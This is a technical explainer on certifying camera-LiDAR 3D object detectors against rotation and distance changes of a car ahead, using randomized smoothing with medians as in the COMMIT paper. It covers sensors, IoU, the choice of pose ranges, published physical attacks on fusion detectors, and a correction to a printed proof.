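# Certified robustness of 3D object detection to changes in an object's pose and position

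## 3D object detection and what a robustness certificate promises

3D object detection locates objects such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists in three-dimensional space from sensor data. In a self-driving car, a neural network called the detector does this many times a second. Other software uses its output to track the objects, predict where they will go and plan a path around them.

A detector that finds a car in one position may miss it after the car turns a few degrees or moves a few metres farther away. A pose change is such a rotation or displacement of the object relative to the sensors. A certificate is a proof that the detector's output stays within given limits for every pose change in a stated range. In *COMMIT* (AAAI 2025), Huang, Chu and colleagues presented what they describe as the first method for producing such certificates for detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR,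 a laser-based distance sensor.

### What the sensors record

A camera image is a grid of pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. In nuScenes, a driving dataset that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded in Boston and Singapore, each image measures 1600 by 900 pixels, so it contains 4.32 million numbers. These carry colour, texture and edges, which help to tell one type of object from another, but they don't measure distance. An image-based detector has to infer depth, and Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022) note in their survey, *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, that such estimates normally have large errors.

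LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance directly, by sending out laser beams and measuring their reflections. Each reflection gives a range and two angles, which are converted into a point with three coordinates. The result is a point cloud, an unordered list of N points, or 3N numbers. The LiDAR on the nuScenes cars has 32 beams and is accurate to about 2 cm. It scans 20 times a second and returns up to 1.4 million points a second, so at most 70,000 per scan. The points thin out quickly with distance. Caesar and colleagues counted up to 12,000 points on an object 3 m away and no more than about 100 on one 80 m away.

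A pose change alters both the camera image and the laser scan. When the car ahead turns by ten degrees, its outline in the image changes, a different part of its side comes into view, and the laser beams hit different spots on the bodywork. No short formula gives the new pixel values from the angle, which is one reason proofs about pose are harder than proofs about a uniform change in brightness.

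### What the detector returns

For each object it finds, the detector returns a box, a class label such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The box is a cuboid that seven numbers describe:

B = (cx, cy, cz, w, h, l, r)

The first three are the coordinates of its centre, the next three its width, height and length, and r is its yaw, the rotation about the vertical axis. In the coordinate system of the *COMMIT* preprint (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the first axis points left, the second down and the third forward, so cz is roughly the distance to a car straight ahead. A solid body has two other angles of rotation, but as the survey *3D Object Detection from Images for Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes, most driving applications consider only yaw.

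The number of boxes varies from scene to scene. A typical detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects and then prunes them. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the first work to certify object detectors on ordinary images, describes the usual procedure. The detector discards every box whose score falls below a threshold, then repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring remaining box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. A small drop in a box's score can therefore remove a car from the output.

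Detectors differ in which sensor data they use. Camera-only detectors have rich appearance and poor depth; LiDAR-only detectors have accurate geometry but few points on distant objects and little information about what a surface looks like. Fusion detectors take both inputs. Some attach image features to individual LiDAR points, while others convert both inputs into a common map seen from above. Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, compare representative designs on the nuScenes test set by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the objects and penalises false reports. The camera-only detectors score between 35.8 and 42.2, the LiDAR-only ones between 52.8 and 65.5, and the fusion detectors between 66.8 and 72.5. (The camera-only entries date from 2021 and 2022, so the gap is probably wider in this table than it is today.)

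Fusing camera and LiDAR data does not necessarily make a detector more robust. One sensor can make up for the other, but this works best when only one is degraded, and a pose change alters both inputs at once. Zhao and colleagues start from the observation that a degraded signal from either sensor can spoil the fused result.

### Measuring a box by its overlap

The usual measure of a predicted box's quality is intersection over union (IoU), the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the volume they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

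A car 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high has a bounding box of 12 m³. If the detector gets the size and yaw right but places the box 1 m too far forward, the predicted and true boxes share 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9 m³ and together cover 12 + 12 − 9 = 15 m³, so the IoU is 9/15 = 0.6. If the 1 m error is sideways instead, the boxes share 6 m³ out of 18 m³, and the IoU falls to 0.33.

The required overlap is a convention. For boxes drawn on the image, the KITTI driving benchmark's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* requires 70% for a car and 50% for a pedestrian or cyclist. Huang and colleagues report their main results at an IoU of 0.5, measured in volume. At that threshold, the predicted box for the car above can be off by up to 1.33 m along the car's length or 0.67 m across its width.

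IoU also combines several kinds of error into one number. A box with the right centre but a length of only 2.4 m has an IoU of 0.6, the same as the full-sized box 1 m out of place, although the two errors have different consequences for a car that has to brake. For this reason, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), who study attacks on LiDAR detectors, measure errors of position, size and orientation separately. The nuScenes benchmark matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU, because a slightly misplaced box around something as narrow as a pedestrian can have an IoU of 0.

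### Testing, searching and proving

The simplest way to examine robustness is to test the detector on a sample of conditions. For instance, one can turn the car ahead to seven angles and count how often the detector finds it. Published benchmarks test other disturbances in the same way. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), for example, evaluates detectors under 27 fixed corruptions of camera and LiDAR data. These tests give a fair picture of typical performance, but they don't rule out failure at an angle between two sampled ones.

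One can search for that bad angle by following the gradient of the detector's output towards lower confidence, or by trying a very fine grid of poses and keeping the worst result. Huang and colleagues use a grid with steps of 0.01°. A failure found this way is conclusive, since anyone can run the detector on that input and see it fail. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence, because it depends on how good the search was. Chandorkar and colleagues tested each of their detectors against five attacks, which add, remove or move LiDAR points or disturb the network's internal features. For CenterPoint, a widely used LiDAR detector, the attack that shifts points cut average precision on nuScenes cars by 65.5%. Another attack left it practically unchanged, so someone who had tried only that one would have thought the detector safe.

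A proof covers every pose in the range, including untested ones. To do this, it must limit how far the output can move between one grid point and the next, which a grid of tests alone cannot do. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a systematic review of certified robustness, describes attack and proof as approaching the same quantity from two sides. Let m be the detector's true lowest confidence over a range of poses. A search returns a value at or above m because it evaluates only the poses it visits. A proof returns a value at or below m. If the search finds 0.85 and the proof guarantees 0.82, m lies between the two and is known to within 0.03.

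The gap is often wide. For MVX-Net, one of the fusion detectors in *COMMIT*, the search over rotations of up to 30° either way found no scenario in which the smoothed version's IoU fell below 0.5, but the method could not certify that threshold in any scenario. Li and colleagues stress that when certification fails, the detector may really fail somewhere, or the bound may be too loose to show that it does not.

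### The two certification goals

Huang and colleagues consider a scene with one vehicle ahead. Write x for the image, p for the point cloud and z for the pose parameter, which is an angle for rotations and a distance for displacements. Let Tx(x, z) and Tp(p, z) be the image and the point cloud that the sensors would record with the vehicle in pose z, and let S be the range of poses to certify, for instance all angles from −30° to 30°. The goals are then:

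- **Detection:** for every z in S, the confidence score s(Tx(x, z), Tp(p, z)) ≥ η.
- **IoU:** for every z in S, IoU(B(Tx(x, z), Tp(p, z)), B\*(z)) ≥ v.

Here s is the score of the detector's most confident box for the vehicle, B is the predicted box, and B\*(z) is the true box in pose z. The system reports a vehicle when s is above the threshold η, which is usually 0.8. The user chooses the value v. Each statement applies to a single scene, so published results give a certified rate, the share of test scenes in which the statement holds.

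Neither the detection goal nor the IoU goal is enough on its own. A detector that reported a car ahead with confidence 0.9 whatever its sensors recorded would meet the detection goal in every scene but be useless. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same point about classifiers. One that gives a constant answer receives a certificate for every input, because such a certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. The IoU goal is harder to meet trivially, since it compares the output with the true box, which a simulator provides exactly. But a well-placed box with a confidence of 0.3 never reaches the planning software. Neither goal limits false alarms.

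### Certainty and statistical confidence

Some certificates are proofs, while others hold with a stated statistical confidence. Li and colleagues call a method deterministic if it never certifies an input for which a failure exists within the range, and probabilistic if it may do so with probability at most α, a small number fixed in advance.

Deterministic methods typically work through the network layer by layer and bound the values that each layer can produce. VNN-COMP, the annual competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on, gives a tool 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on the network's output and splits the problem into smaller cases where those bounds are too loose. Rounding is still a problem, because many verifiers model the network in exact real numbers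 while the network itself runs in finite precision. The organisers therefore put counterexamples that hold only to within 0.0001 in a separate category.

Large detectors are hard to certify because of the computation required. Deciding exactly whether a network is robust is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Faster deterministic methods give looser bounds. Detectors add further difficulties because they output a list of boxes whose length varies, and the network's output goes through the pruning step before becoming the final result.

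*COMMIT* uses randomized smoothing, a probabilistic method that runs the detector on many noisy copies of the input and takes the medians of the outputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, for classifiers, that smoothing treats the model as a black box because the proof needs only its outputs. Nobody can compute the exact distribution of those outputs, so it has to be estimated from a finite sample, and an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. Huang and colleagues set the overall confidence at 95% (α = 0.05). The guarantee still covers all poses, and the remaining 5% is the allowed chance that unlucky sampling produced a false certificate.

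### Gaussian noise, medians and percentiles

The noise in smoothing follows the Gaussian, or normal, distribution, which is a bell curve. The mean is its centre, and the standard deviation σ measures its width. About 68% of draws fall within one σ of the mean and about 95% within two. The standard Gaussian has mean 0 and σ = 1.

The cumulative function Φ of the standard normal distribution gives the probability that a draw is at most a given number. Half of all draws are at most 0, so Φ(0) = 0.5. Similarly, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ goes from a probability back to a number, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1. For example, an event that occurs whenever the draw is at most 0 has probability 0.5. If the distribution shifts one unit to the right, that probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) − 1) = Φ(−1), or about 0.16. A pose change similarly shifts the centre of the noisy inputs, and Φ converts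 the size of that shift, measured in units of σ, into a limit on how much any probability can change.

The median of a set of numbers is the middle one after sorting. It is also the 50th percentile, where the p-th percentile is the value that p per cent of the numbers do not exceed. Suppose five noisy copies of a scene give confidence scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.05 and 0.89. The one low score pulls the mean down to 0.73, while the median is 0.89. Chiang and colleagues chose medians because box coordinates have no natural upper or lower limit, so a single extreme prediction can move a mean almost anywhere and make any guarantee about it nearly useless.

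Percentiles also make the sampling error easy to control. With 1,000 noisy copies, the estimate of the median is around the 500th score in ascending order, but the true median could be somewhat lower. The number of scores at or below the true median behaves like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, which is at least 474 with a probability of just over 95%. The 474th score is therefore a lower bound on the true median with 95% confidence, whatever network produced the scores.

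## Choosing which changes of pose and position to certify

A certificate covers only the pose changes in its range S, so anyone certifying a detector must first choose the kind of change and its limits. A narrow range leaves out situations that occur on the road, but a very wide one may include poses at which the detector fails, and then no method can certify the detector over that range. Huang and colleagues chose one range in which the car ahead turns by up to 30° either way and another in which its distance varies between 10 and 15 m.

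### Evidence that geometry upsets fusion detectors

Physical attacks are part of the motivation. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for one object that would deceive both sensors. Designers of fusion detectors had long assumed that an attacker could deceive only one at a time. A sticker changes an object's colours but hardly affects the LiDAR scan, and laser pulses that fool a LiDAR had no demonstrated effect on camera-based detection. Cao, Wang and colleagues changed the object's shape, which affects both pixels and laser returns. They started from a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the corner points of its surface step by step in whatever direction made detection less likely. They assumed that the attacker knows the network completely.

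Cao and colleagues tested their attack with three types of object, each in 100 KITTI scenes, on the fusion software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. It succeeded more than 91% of the time. Across different approach positions and angles, its average success rate was above 95%. A real LiDAR detector missed a 3D-printed version in 107 of 108 frames. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal cone.

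In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) placed an object on the roof of another vehicle. They optimised its shape and colouring over all the vehicles in a dataset at once (12,284 in KITTI and 77,818 in a larger collection called XENITH), so that one object would work on any of them. It hid many different vehicles from MMF, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data. The camera was the weak point. An object optimised against the image branch had a much larger effect than one optimised against the LiDAR branch alone, which had little effect, and the detector was easier to fool when it used images than when it didn't. Training on attacked examples largely stopped the detector from missing vehicles, but was less effective against the false detections that the object caused far away, which arise partly from errors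 in matching pixels to LiDAR points.

Huang and colleagues cite the work of Cao's group and a 2022 security analysis of camera-LiDAR fusion by Hallyburton and colleagues to challenge the intuition that a second sensor makes a detector safe. But the attacks of Cao's and Tu's groups use objects designed to fool a detector, whereas a car that turns keeps its shape. *COMMIT* itself provides the most direct evidence about pose, from simulated scenes with an unaltered car. Without smoothing, the fusion detector CLOCs detected the car at every angle in 100% of scenes for turns of up to 20°, but in only 3% for turns of up to 30°.

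### Turning by up to 30 degrees

Huang and colleagues justify the 30° limit by saying that cars changing lanes usually turn by less than that and that earlier certification work on images mostly stayed within the same limit. They give no measurements for the claim about lane changes, but simple geometry supports it. A car that holds a heading of 30° to the lane crosses a 3.5 m lane within about 6 m of road. At 50 km/h, a three-second lane change covers about 42 m, so the average heading is about 5°, well below the limit.

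The range covers turning much less well, and turning is how the paper's introduction describes the rotation. A car turning at a junction rotates through 90°, and the range covers the first 30°. Crossing traffic, seen from the side, and oncoming traffic, seen from the front, are outside the range.

The simulated car also turns on the spot, which real cars cannot do. On an arc with a radius of 10 m, a car that has turned by 30° has also moved 5 m forward and 1.3 m sideways. The certificate therefore applies to a car standing at an angle in a given place, but not to a car whose position changes as it turns.

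### Moving between 10 and 15 metres

Huang and colleagues justified the distance range by how the detectors perform rather than by traffic conditions. They tested their detectors at various distances and found that all were accurate below 10 m, but that performance dropped steeply by 15 m. In the 2024 preprint, they gave another reason, that the detectors begin to differ from one another at around 11 m. This approach makes sense for a benchmark, because detectors can't be ranked over a range where they all pass or all fail.

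The range from 10 to 15 m leaves out shorter and longer distances that matter in sudden braking. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the one behind keeps its speed. The gap shrinks from 15 m to 10 m in 1.1 seconds and then falls below 10 m, where there are only ordinary tests. Even with no reaction time, a car braking at 8 m/s² can stop within 15 m only from about 56 km/h or less, so a faster car has to detect a stationary vehicle from farther away. Tu and colleagues evaluated detection on XENITH up to 70 m ahead. The steep drop at 15 m may be partly due to the small images in *COMMIT* (64 by 87 pixels).

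The certificate does not depend on how fast the gap closes, because it covers every distance in the range separately. Braking also turns on the car's brake lights and tips its nose down, but the simulated displacement includes neither effect.

### Changes outside the two ranges

The mathematics of *COMMIT* would also allow other changes, requiring only that a few numbers specify the change completely, so that the same numbers always produce the same sensor data. A sideways offset, as when a car cuts in from the next lane, would take one number, just as distance does, but Huang and colleagues do not test it.

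Pitch and roll, the tilting of a car forwards or sideways, are harder to include. They occur on slopes, over kerbs and under braking. The detection goal would still apply unchanged, but the IoU goal would not, because the detector's seven-number box cannot represent tilt. If a car 4 m long and 1.5 m high tilted forward by 5°, even a box with the correct centre, size and yaw would have an IoU of only about 0.88 with the tilted true box. This is tolerable at a threshold of 0.5, but it leaves less room for other errors.

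Certifying several changes together takes more computation. *COMMIT* certifies yaw and distance one at a time. In its distance tests, for example, the car always faces straight ahead. On a chart of yaw against distance, the certified poses form two lines, while the combinations fill a rectangle spanning 60° of yaw and 5 m of distance. A detector could be certified along both lines and still miss a car at a yaw of 20° and a distance of 13 m.

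The preprint includes a lemma for several parameters, which shows what the rectangle would cost. The existing grids divide yaw into 600 steps of 0.1° and distance into 500 steps of 0.01 m. Together they make 300,000 cells, and at 1,000 noisy copies per cell, one scene would need 300 million runs of the detector instead of 600,000. The bound also becomes looser. Within a cell, the lemma limits the change in the image by adding the largest change that one step in yaw can cause to the largest that one step in distance can cause:

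Mx ≤ (largest change from one yaw step) + (largest change from one distance step)

The same holds for the point cloud. A larger distortion weakens the guarantee, so the steps would probably have to be finer too, which would further increase the number of cells.

### One parameter for both sensors

The functions Tx and Tp, which give the image and the point cloud for each pose, share a single parameter z:

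(x, p) → (Tx(x, z), Tp(p, z))

An image of 64 by 87 pixels contains 16,704 numbers. As z varies from −30° to 30°, the image traces a single curve through the space of possible images, and the certificate has to cover only that curve.

Because z is shared, the image and the LiDAR scan always show the same scene. If the image could show the car at 10° while the scan showed it at −25°, the proof would have to cover combinations that properly working sensors never record. Tu and colleagues criticise earlier attacks on fusion detectors for altering the image and the point cloud independently, which can produce pairs that no physical object could.

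Real sensors can give inconsistent readings, however. A fusion detector uses calibration, the stored data about how each sensor is mounted, to match pixels to LiDAR points. In *Learned Fusion*, Fürst, Jakkamsetty and colleagues (2023) calculate that, at a distance of 40 m, a 1° calibration error displaces a point by 0.7 m, about the size of a pedestrian's box. Heat, vibration and replaced parts can cause such errors during a car's lifetime.

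*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) measures the effect. Its misalignment test adds a random rotation of up to 5° and a random shift to each camera's calibration. In its timing test, one sensor repeats its previous recording in half of all frames, so the image and the point cloud show different moments. The table gives mean average precision on nuScenes.

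| Detector | Sensors | Normal data | Wrong calibration | Camera stuck | LiDAR stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | camera | 34.9 | 24.2 | 17.3 | – |
| PointAugmenting | both | 46.9 | 43.6 | 42.1 | 25.3 |
| MVX-Net | both | 61.0 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 35.2 |
| TransFusion | both | 66.9 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 33.4 |

MVX-Net, which *COMMIT* also tests, loses ten points when the calibration is wrong. TransFusion loses almost nothing, which the benchmark attributes to its making little use of the camera, since adding images improves its overall nuScenes score by only 1.5 points. When the LiDAR is stuck, TransFusion's precision halves.

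*COMMIT*'s certificates cover neither fault. Wrong calibration changes a third input, which the proof treats as fixed, while the image and the point cloud stay the same. A stuck sensor is equivalent to using different values of z for the image and the point cloud. One could certify against either fault by adding parameters, with the drawback described above.

### Moving the object or moving the sensors

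On a road, turning the car ahead changes the sensor data differently from turning the car that carries the sensors. The two would be equivalent for a single object in empty space, where only the relative pose matters, but a road scene also has a background. If the car ahead turns by 5°, the buildings and the road surface stay where they are in the data, whereas if the car carrying the sensors turns by 5°, everything shifts together and a car 10 m ahead moves about 0.9 m to the side.

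In research on robustness, "rotation" can mean rotation of the whole scene or of a single object. In *Robust Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection via Detachable Latent Diffusion*, Qu, Mei and colleagues (2025) include rotation, scaling and offset of the whole point cloud among the disturbances caused by sensors or the environment. They train a LiDAR detector, RSDNet, to handle these disturbances by perturbing its internal features. A detector that tolerates a rotated scene may still fail when only one car in the scene is rotated, and vice versa. *COMMIT*'s certificates cover only changes to the car ahead, while other certification methods cover camera motion.

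### Why a turning car has no formula

The formula for rotating a whole point cloud is easy to write down. It multiplies each point by the same rotation matrix, so the number of points stays the same and every new point corresponds to one old point. A uniform change in brightness is even simpler, since it adds the same number to every pixel. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier smoothing methods for such changes use the formula in their proofs, but they had no formula for a turning car.

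The original image does not contain enough information to compute the new one. As the car turns, a door comes into view whose colour the original image does not show. The car also covers some of the background and uncovers other parts. The result therefore depends on the whole three-dimensional scene, including surfaces that x does not show, even though the notation Tx(x, z) suggests a function of the image x.

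Similar problems arise with LiDAR. The sensor emits laser beams in fixed directions, so when a car turns, some beams hit a different object than before. Seen from behind, a car 4 m long and 2 m wide has an outline 2 m across. After the car turns by 30°, the outline is about 3.7 m across. Beams that used to pass beside the car now strike it, so the points they produced on the road or on a wall behind the car disappear.

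Tu and colleagues' rendering procedure generates rays according to the sensor's specifications, such as the number of beams and the rotation rate, and calculates where each ray first meets the surface of the inserted object. It then compares the new points with those already in the scan and discards whichever are farther away, since a laser cannot pass through the nearer surface. For the image, it estimates the depth of every pixel to decide which parts of the object are visible. Because these steps involve many yes-or-no decisions about what blocks what, the result does not reduce to a short expression in the angle.

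### Rendering the poses in a simulator

The proof in *COMMIT* uses only the results of Tx and Tp at chosen values of z, so it doesn't require a formula. Huang and colleagues get these results from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They place the car with the sensors at one of 15 random points in a virtual town, put another car in front of it, set the angle or distance, and record the image and the LiDAR scan. Then they change the pose slightly and record again.

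A grid with steps of 0.1° requires about 600 poses per scene, or about 37,000 pairs of image and scan for the 62 rotation scenes. The search for failures uses steps of 0.01° and requires ten times as many. The simulator can keep the light, the pedestrians and everything else the same while the car is set to each angle, which would be impossible on a real street.

One possible compromise is to insert a rendered object into a real recording, as Tu and colleagues do, so that the background is real sensor data. To certify a turning car this way, one would have to erase the original car and fill in whatever it had hidden. Tu and colleagues leave out shadows, transparency and reflective materials, all of which matter more for a car with windows and polished paint than for a small object on a roof.

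### Comparing point clouds of different sizes

The certificate depends on how much the inputs differ between neighbouring poses. For two images, this difference is easy to calculate because pixels in the same position correspond. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. For point clouds, the same calculation requires equal numbers of points and a rule for pairing them.

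Huang and colleagues do not explain how they pair the points, which come in no fixed order, or what happens when the number of points changes between poses. Pairing points by their position in the list can give a large distance between identical clouds. If a cloud consists of two points 1 m apart, and the next recording lists them in reverse order, the calculated distance is √2 ≈ 1.4 m, although nothing has moved. The noise level σp for the rotation tests is 0.25, so with coordinates in metres this distance would be 5.7 standard deviations, enough to make the guarantee worthless.

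Pairing the points that come from the same laser beam, fired in the same direction, is a natural rule, but it fails at the edges of the car. In the middle of a surface, a small turn moves each point by only millimetres. At an edge, the same turn can make a beam miss the car and hit a wall 30 m behind it, and that one point would contribute 120 standard deviations. Because the car's outline changes throughout the turn, this is practically certain to happen somewhere in the range, and one bad step is enough to spoil the certificate for the whole range. The rule is therefore hard to reconcile with the certificates that Huang and colleagues report for detectors that use LiDAR.

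One could also choose the pairing with the smallest total distance. This is valid if the detector's output doesn't depend on the order of the points, because the noise has the same distribution for every point. But the two clouds must still have the same number of points. Noise on 1,000 points consists of 3,000 random numbers and noise on 1,010 points of 3,030, and the proof doesn't work when these counts differ. One could add dummy points or keep a fixed number from each scan, but the certificate would then apply to the detector with this step included.

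The choice affects every certificate for a detector that uses LiDAR, and other researchers must know it to recalculate the distortion Mp. The preprint's experimental check of how distances behave within small ranges of poses does not reveal the choice either, because it plots only distances between images.

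## Turning a detector into a smoothed detector

The distance between two recordings matters only if it limits how far the detector's output can move between them. For a network as large as a modern detector, known methods give very loose limits, and a tiny change in the input can alter the output completely. Randomized smoothing instead runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and summarizes the outputs, for example by taking their median. It then limits how far this summary can move. The original network is the base detector, and the version that returns the summary is the smoothed detector.

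### Voting on noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact guarantee for image classifiers. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, repeats this many times, and returns the class that the base classifier picks most often. Suppose the base classifier picks the winning class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. The winner then stays the same for every change to the image whose Euclidean length is below

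R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.84 and pB = 0.16, for example, R = 0.125 × (1 + 1) = 0.25.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two similar images largely overlap. The copies of the original image form a cloud centred on it, and those of the changed image form the same cloud shifted by a distance d. If d is half of σ, the two clouds share about 80% of their probability, however many pixels the image has.

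Now take any set of inputs, such as all those that the base classifier labels "car", and let P be the probability that a noisy copy falls into it. When the cloud shifts, P changes most if the set has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In this worst case only one dimension matters, and the bell curve gives the answer. If P′ is the probability after the shift, then for every possible set

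Φ⁻¹(P) − d/σ ≤ Φ⁻¹(P′) ≤ Φ⁻¹(P) + d/σ

All the guarantees below depend on this shift rule. Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from pA and pB alone. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their classifier labeled 49% of images correctly with a certificate for changes of length up to 0.5. An ImageNet picture contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1, so a change of length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each number by about a third of one of the usual 255 brightness steps. A car that turns by several degrees changes the image far more than that, so Huang and colleagues apply smoothing separately to each small step of the turn.

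### Why averages give poor bounds for boxes

Averaging works well for votes because each vote is 0 or 1, so the average is a probability and the shift rule applies to it directly. The rule also holds for the average of any other output between 0 and 1. One can apply it to a box coordinate by rescaling the coordinate's whole possible range to that interval, but the resulting bounds are very wide.

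Suppose a detector can place a car anywhere from 0 to 70 m ahead, and its average answer over the noisy copies is 12 m. On the squeezed scale this is 12/70 ≈ 0.17, and Φ⁻¹(0.17) ≈ −0.95. If the input changes by half of σ, the new average can be anywhere between 70 × Φ(−1.45) ≈ 5 m and 70 × Φ(−0.45) ≈ 23 m. The bound would be just as wide if every noisy copy had given exactly 12 m, because it depends only on the average.

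Chiang and colleagues point out that such bounds are also loosest in the middle of the range. For a car at 35 m, they run from 22 m to 48 m. Allowing the detector a longer range widens them further.

Another drawback of averaging is that if half of the noisy copies produce a box around one car and half a box around its neighbour, the average box lies in the gap between them. A median is always a value that the base detector can produce. But *COMMIT* takes the median of each of the seven box numbers separately, so this holds for each number but not for the whole box, which may combine the length from one copy with the yaw from another.

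### How far a percentile can move

Write s(x + G) for the confidence score on an input x with Gaussian noise G. For a share q between 0 and 1, the percentile function is

h(q, x) = sup { y : P[s(x + G) ≤ y] ≤ q }

where "sup" means the upper limit of all values y that satisfy the condition. The smoothed detector returns h(0.5, x), the median. Suppose the input now changes by δ, a change of Euclidean length d. Chiang and colleagues proved that the q-th percentile after the change is no lower than a somewhat lower percentile before it:

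h(q, x + δ) ≥ h(q₋, x), where q₋ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ)

To derive this, pick a threshold t just below h(q₋, x) and keep it fixed. By the definition of the percentile, at most a share q₋ of the noisy scores for the original input are at or below t:

P[s(x + G) ≤ t] ≤ q₋

The inputs with a score of at most t form a set, so the shift rule applies to the probability of landing in it. After the change,

Φ⁻¹(P[s(x + δ + G) ≤ t]) ≤ Φ⁻¹(q₋) + d/σ = Φ⁻¹(q)

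The last step inserts the definition of q₋. Since Φ is increasing, at most a share q of the new scores are at or below t, so the new q-th percentile is at least t. Because this holds for every t below h(q₋, x), the new percentile is at least h(q₋, x). The same argument in the other direction gives an upper bound, with q₊ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + d/σ).

For the median, q = 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(q) = 0. If the input changes by half of σ, then q₋ = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31. The new median is therefore at least as high as the old 31st percentile. With 1,000 noisy copies, this is roughly the 309th score from the bottom instead of the 500th. Larger changes push the percentiles outwards quickly:

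| Input change divided by σ | Lower percentile | Upper percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 69 |
| 1 | 16 | 84 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 97.7 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 99.87 |

How much the certified lower bound drops depends on how well the noisy copies agree. If 99% of them give a score above 0.85, the median is certified to stay above 0.8 under a change of 2σ. If the base detector misses the car in 30% of the copies, the lower bound collapses once q₋ falls to 0.3, at d = 0.52σ. For a fixed threshold, this is the same as Cohen's vote. Each copy counts as a vote on whether the score exceeds 0.8, and with two possible answers and pA = 0.7, the radius R is also 0.52σ.

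### Separate noise for the camera and the LiDAR

Pixel values and point coordinates have different units, so *COMMIT* allows separate noise levels, σx for the image and σp for the point cloud. The shift rule assumes a single σ. To satisfy this, one multiplies all point coordinates by σx/σp and has the detector undo the scaling before it processes them. The detector's output stays the same, but the noise on the rescaled points has standard deviation σx, like the noise on the pixels.

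Let Mx be the distance between two images and Mp the distance between the two point clouds that belong to them. After rescaling, the second distance is (σx/σp)Mp, and by Pythagoras the distance between the combined inputs is

√(Mx² + (σx²/σp²) Mp²)

Dividing by the common noise level σx gives the normalised distortion:

ε = √(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)

ε is the total change measured in units of noise, and it replaces d/σ in the formulas for the percentiles. Suppose the image changes by 0.1 and the point cloud by 0.05, and both noise levels are 0.25. Then ε = √(0.4² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.45, and the bound uses the 33rd percentile. Doubling the point cloud's noise level, σp, would lower ε only to 0.41, because most of the distortion comes from the image.

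The two-sensor formula follows the same logic as a more general result for classifiers. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* that each input number can have its own noise level. One divides the change in each number by its noise level and then measures the total length as usual. Their theorem also covers noise that is correlated between inputs, as long as the transformation that shapes the noise can be undone.

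Huang and colleagues used the same noise level for both sensors in all their main tests. Their pseudocode for running the smoothed detector on boxes mistakenly adds noise of level σx to the point cloud. This makes no difference when the two levels are equal, but the pseudocode would need correcting for use with different levels.

### An error in the printed proof

The proof of the two-sensor theorem in the appendix of the *COMMIT* preprint contains a more serious slip. Huang and colleagues write that, after the pose change, Φ⁻¹ of the probability of a score at or below the threshold is at least Φ⁻¹(q₋) − ε, and that this equals Φ⁻¹(q). (They multiply everything by σx, which doesn't affect the comparison.) But if q = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(q₋) is −0.5, so Φ⁻¹(q₋) − ε is −1, while Φ⁻¹(q) is 0.

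The printed inequality is also reversed. It gives a lower limit on the probability that a noisy score is at or below the threshold, but showing that the median stays high requires an upper limit.

Both errors disappear if "at least … minus" becomes "at most … plus":

Φ⁻¹(P[new score ≤ t]) ≤ Φ⁻¹(q₋) + ε = Φ⁻¹(q)

This is the derivation above, with ε in place of d/σ. The printed proof also needs a correction to the threshold t, which it takes from the original input (x, p). The threshold must instead come from the rendered pose that the new pose is compared with, and it must stay fixed during the comparison.

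With these changes, the theorem holds as stated. The error doesn't affect the published certificates, because the pseudocode computes the percentile with the correct formula, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) − ε). The error may come from the proof by Chiang and colleagues, which is written out for the upper bound. In that case "at least … minus" is correct, because the starting percentile is q₊ and Φ⁻¹(q₊) − d/σ = Φ⁻¹(q).

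### Preparing the base detector for noise

The theorem holds for any base detector, but the certificate is useless if the detector performs poorly on noisy inputs. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that had not been trained on noisy data. One, which recognises smiles in photographs of faces, had a certified accuracy under ordinary Gaussian noise of 93% at σ = 0.02, 72% at σ = 0.1 and 45% at σ = 0.5.

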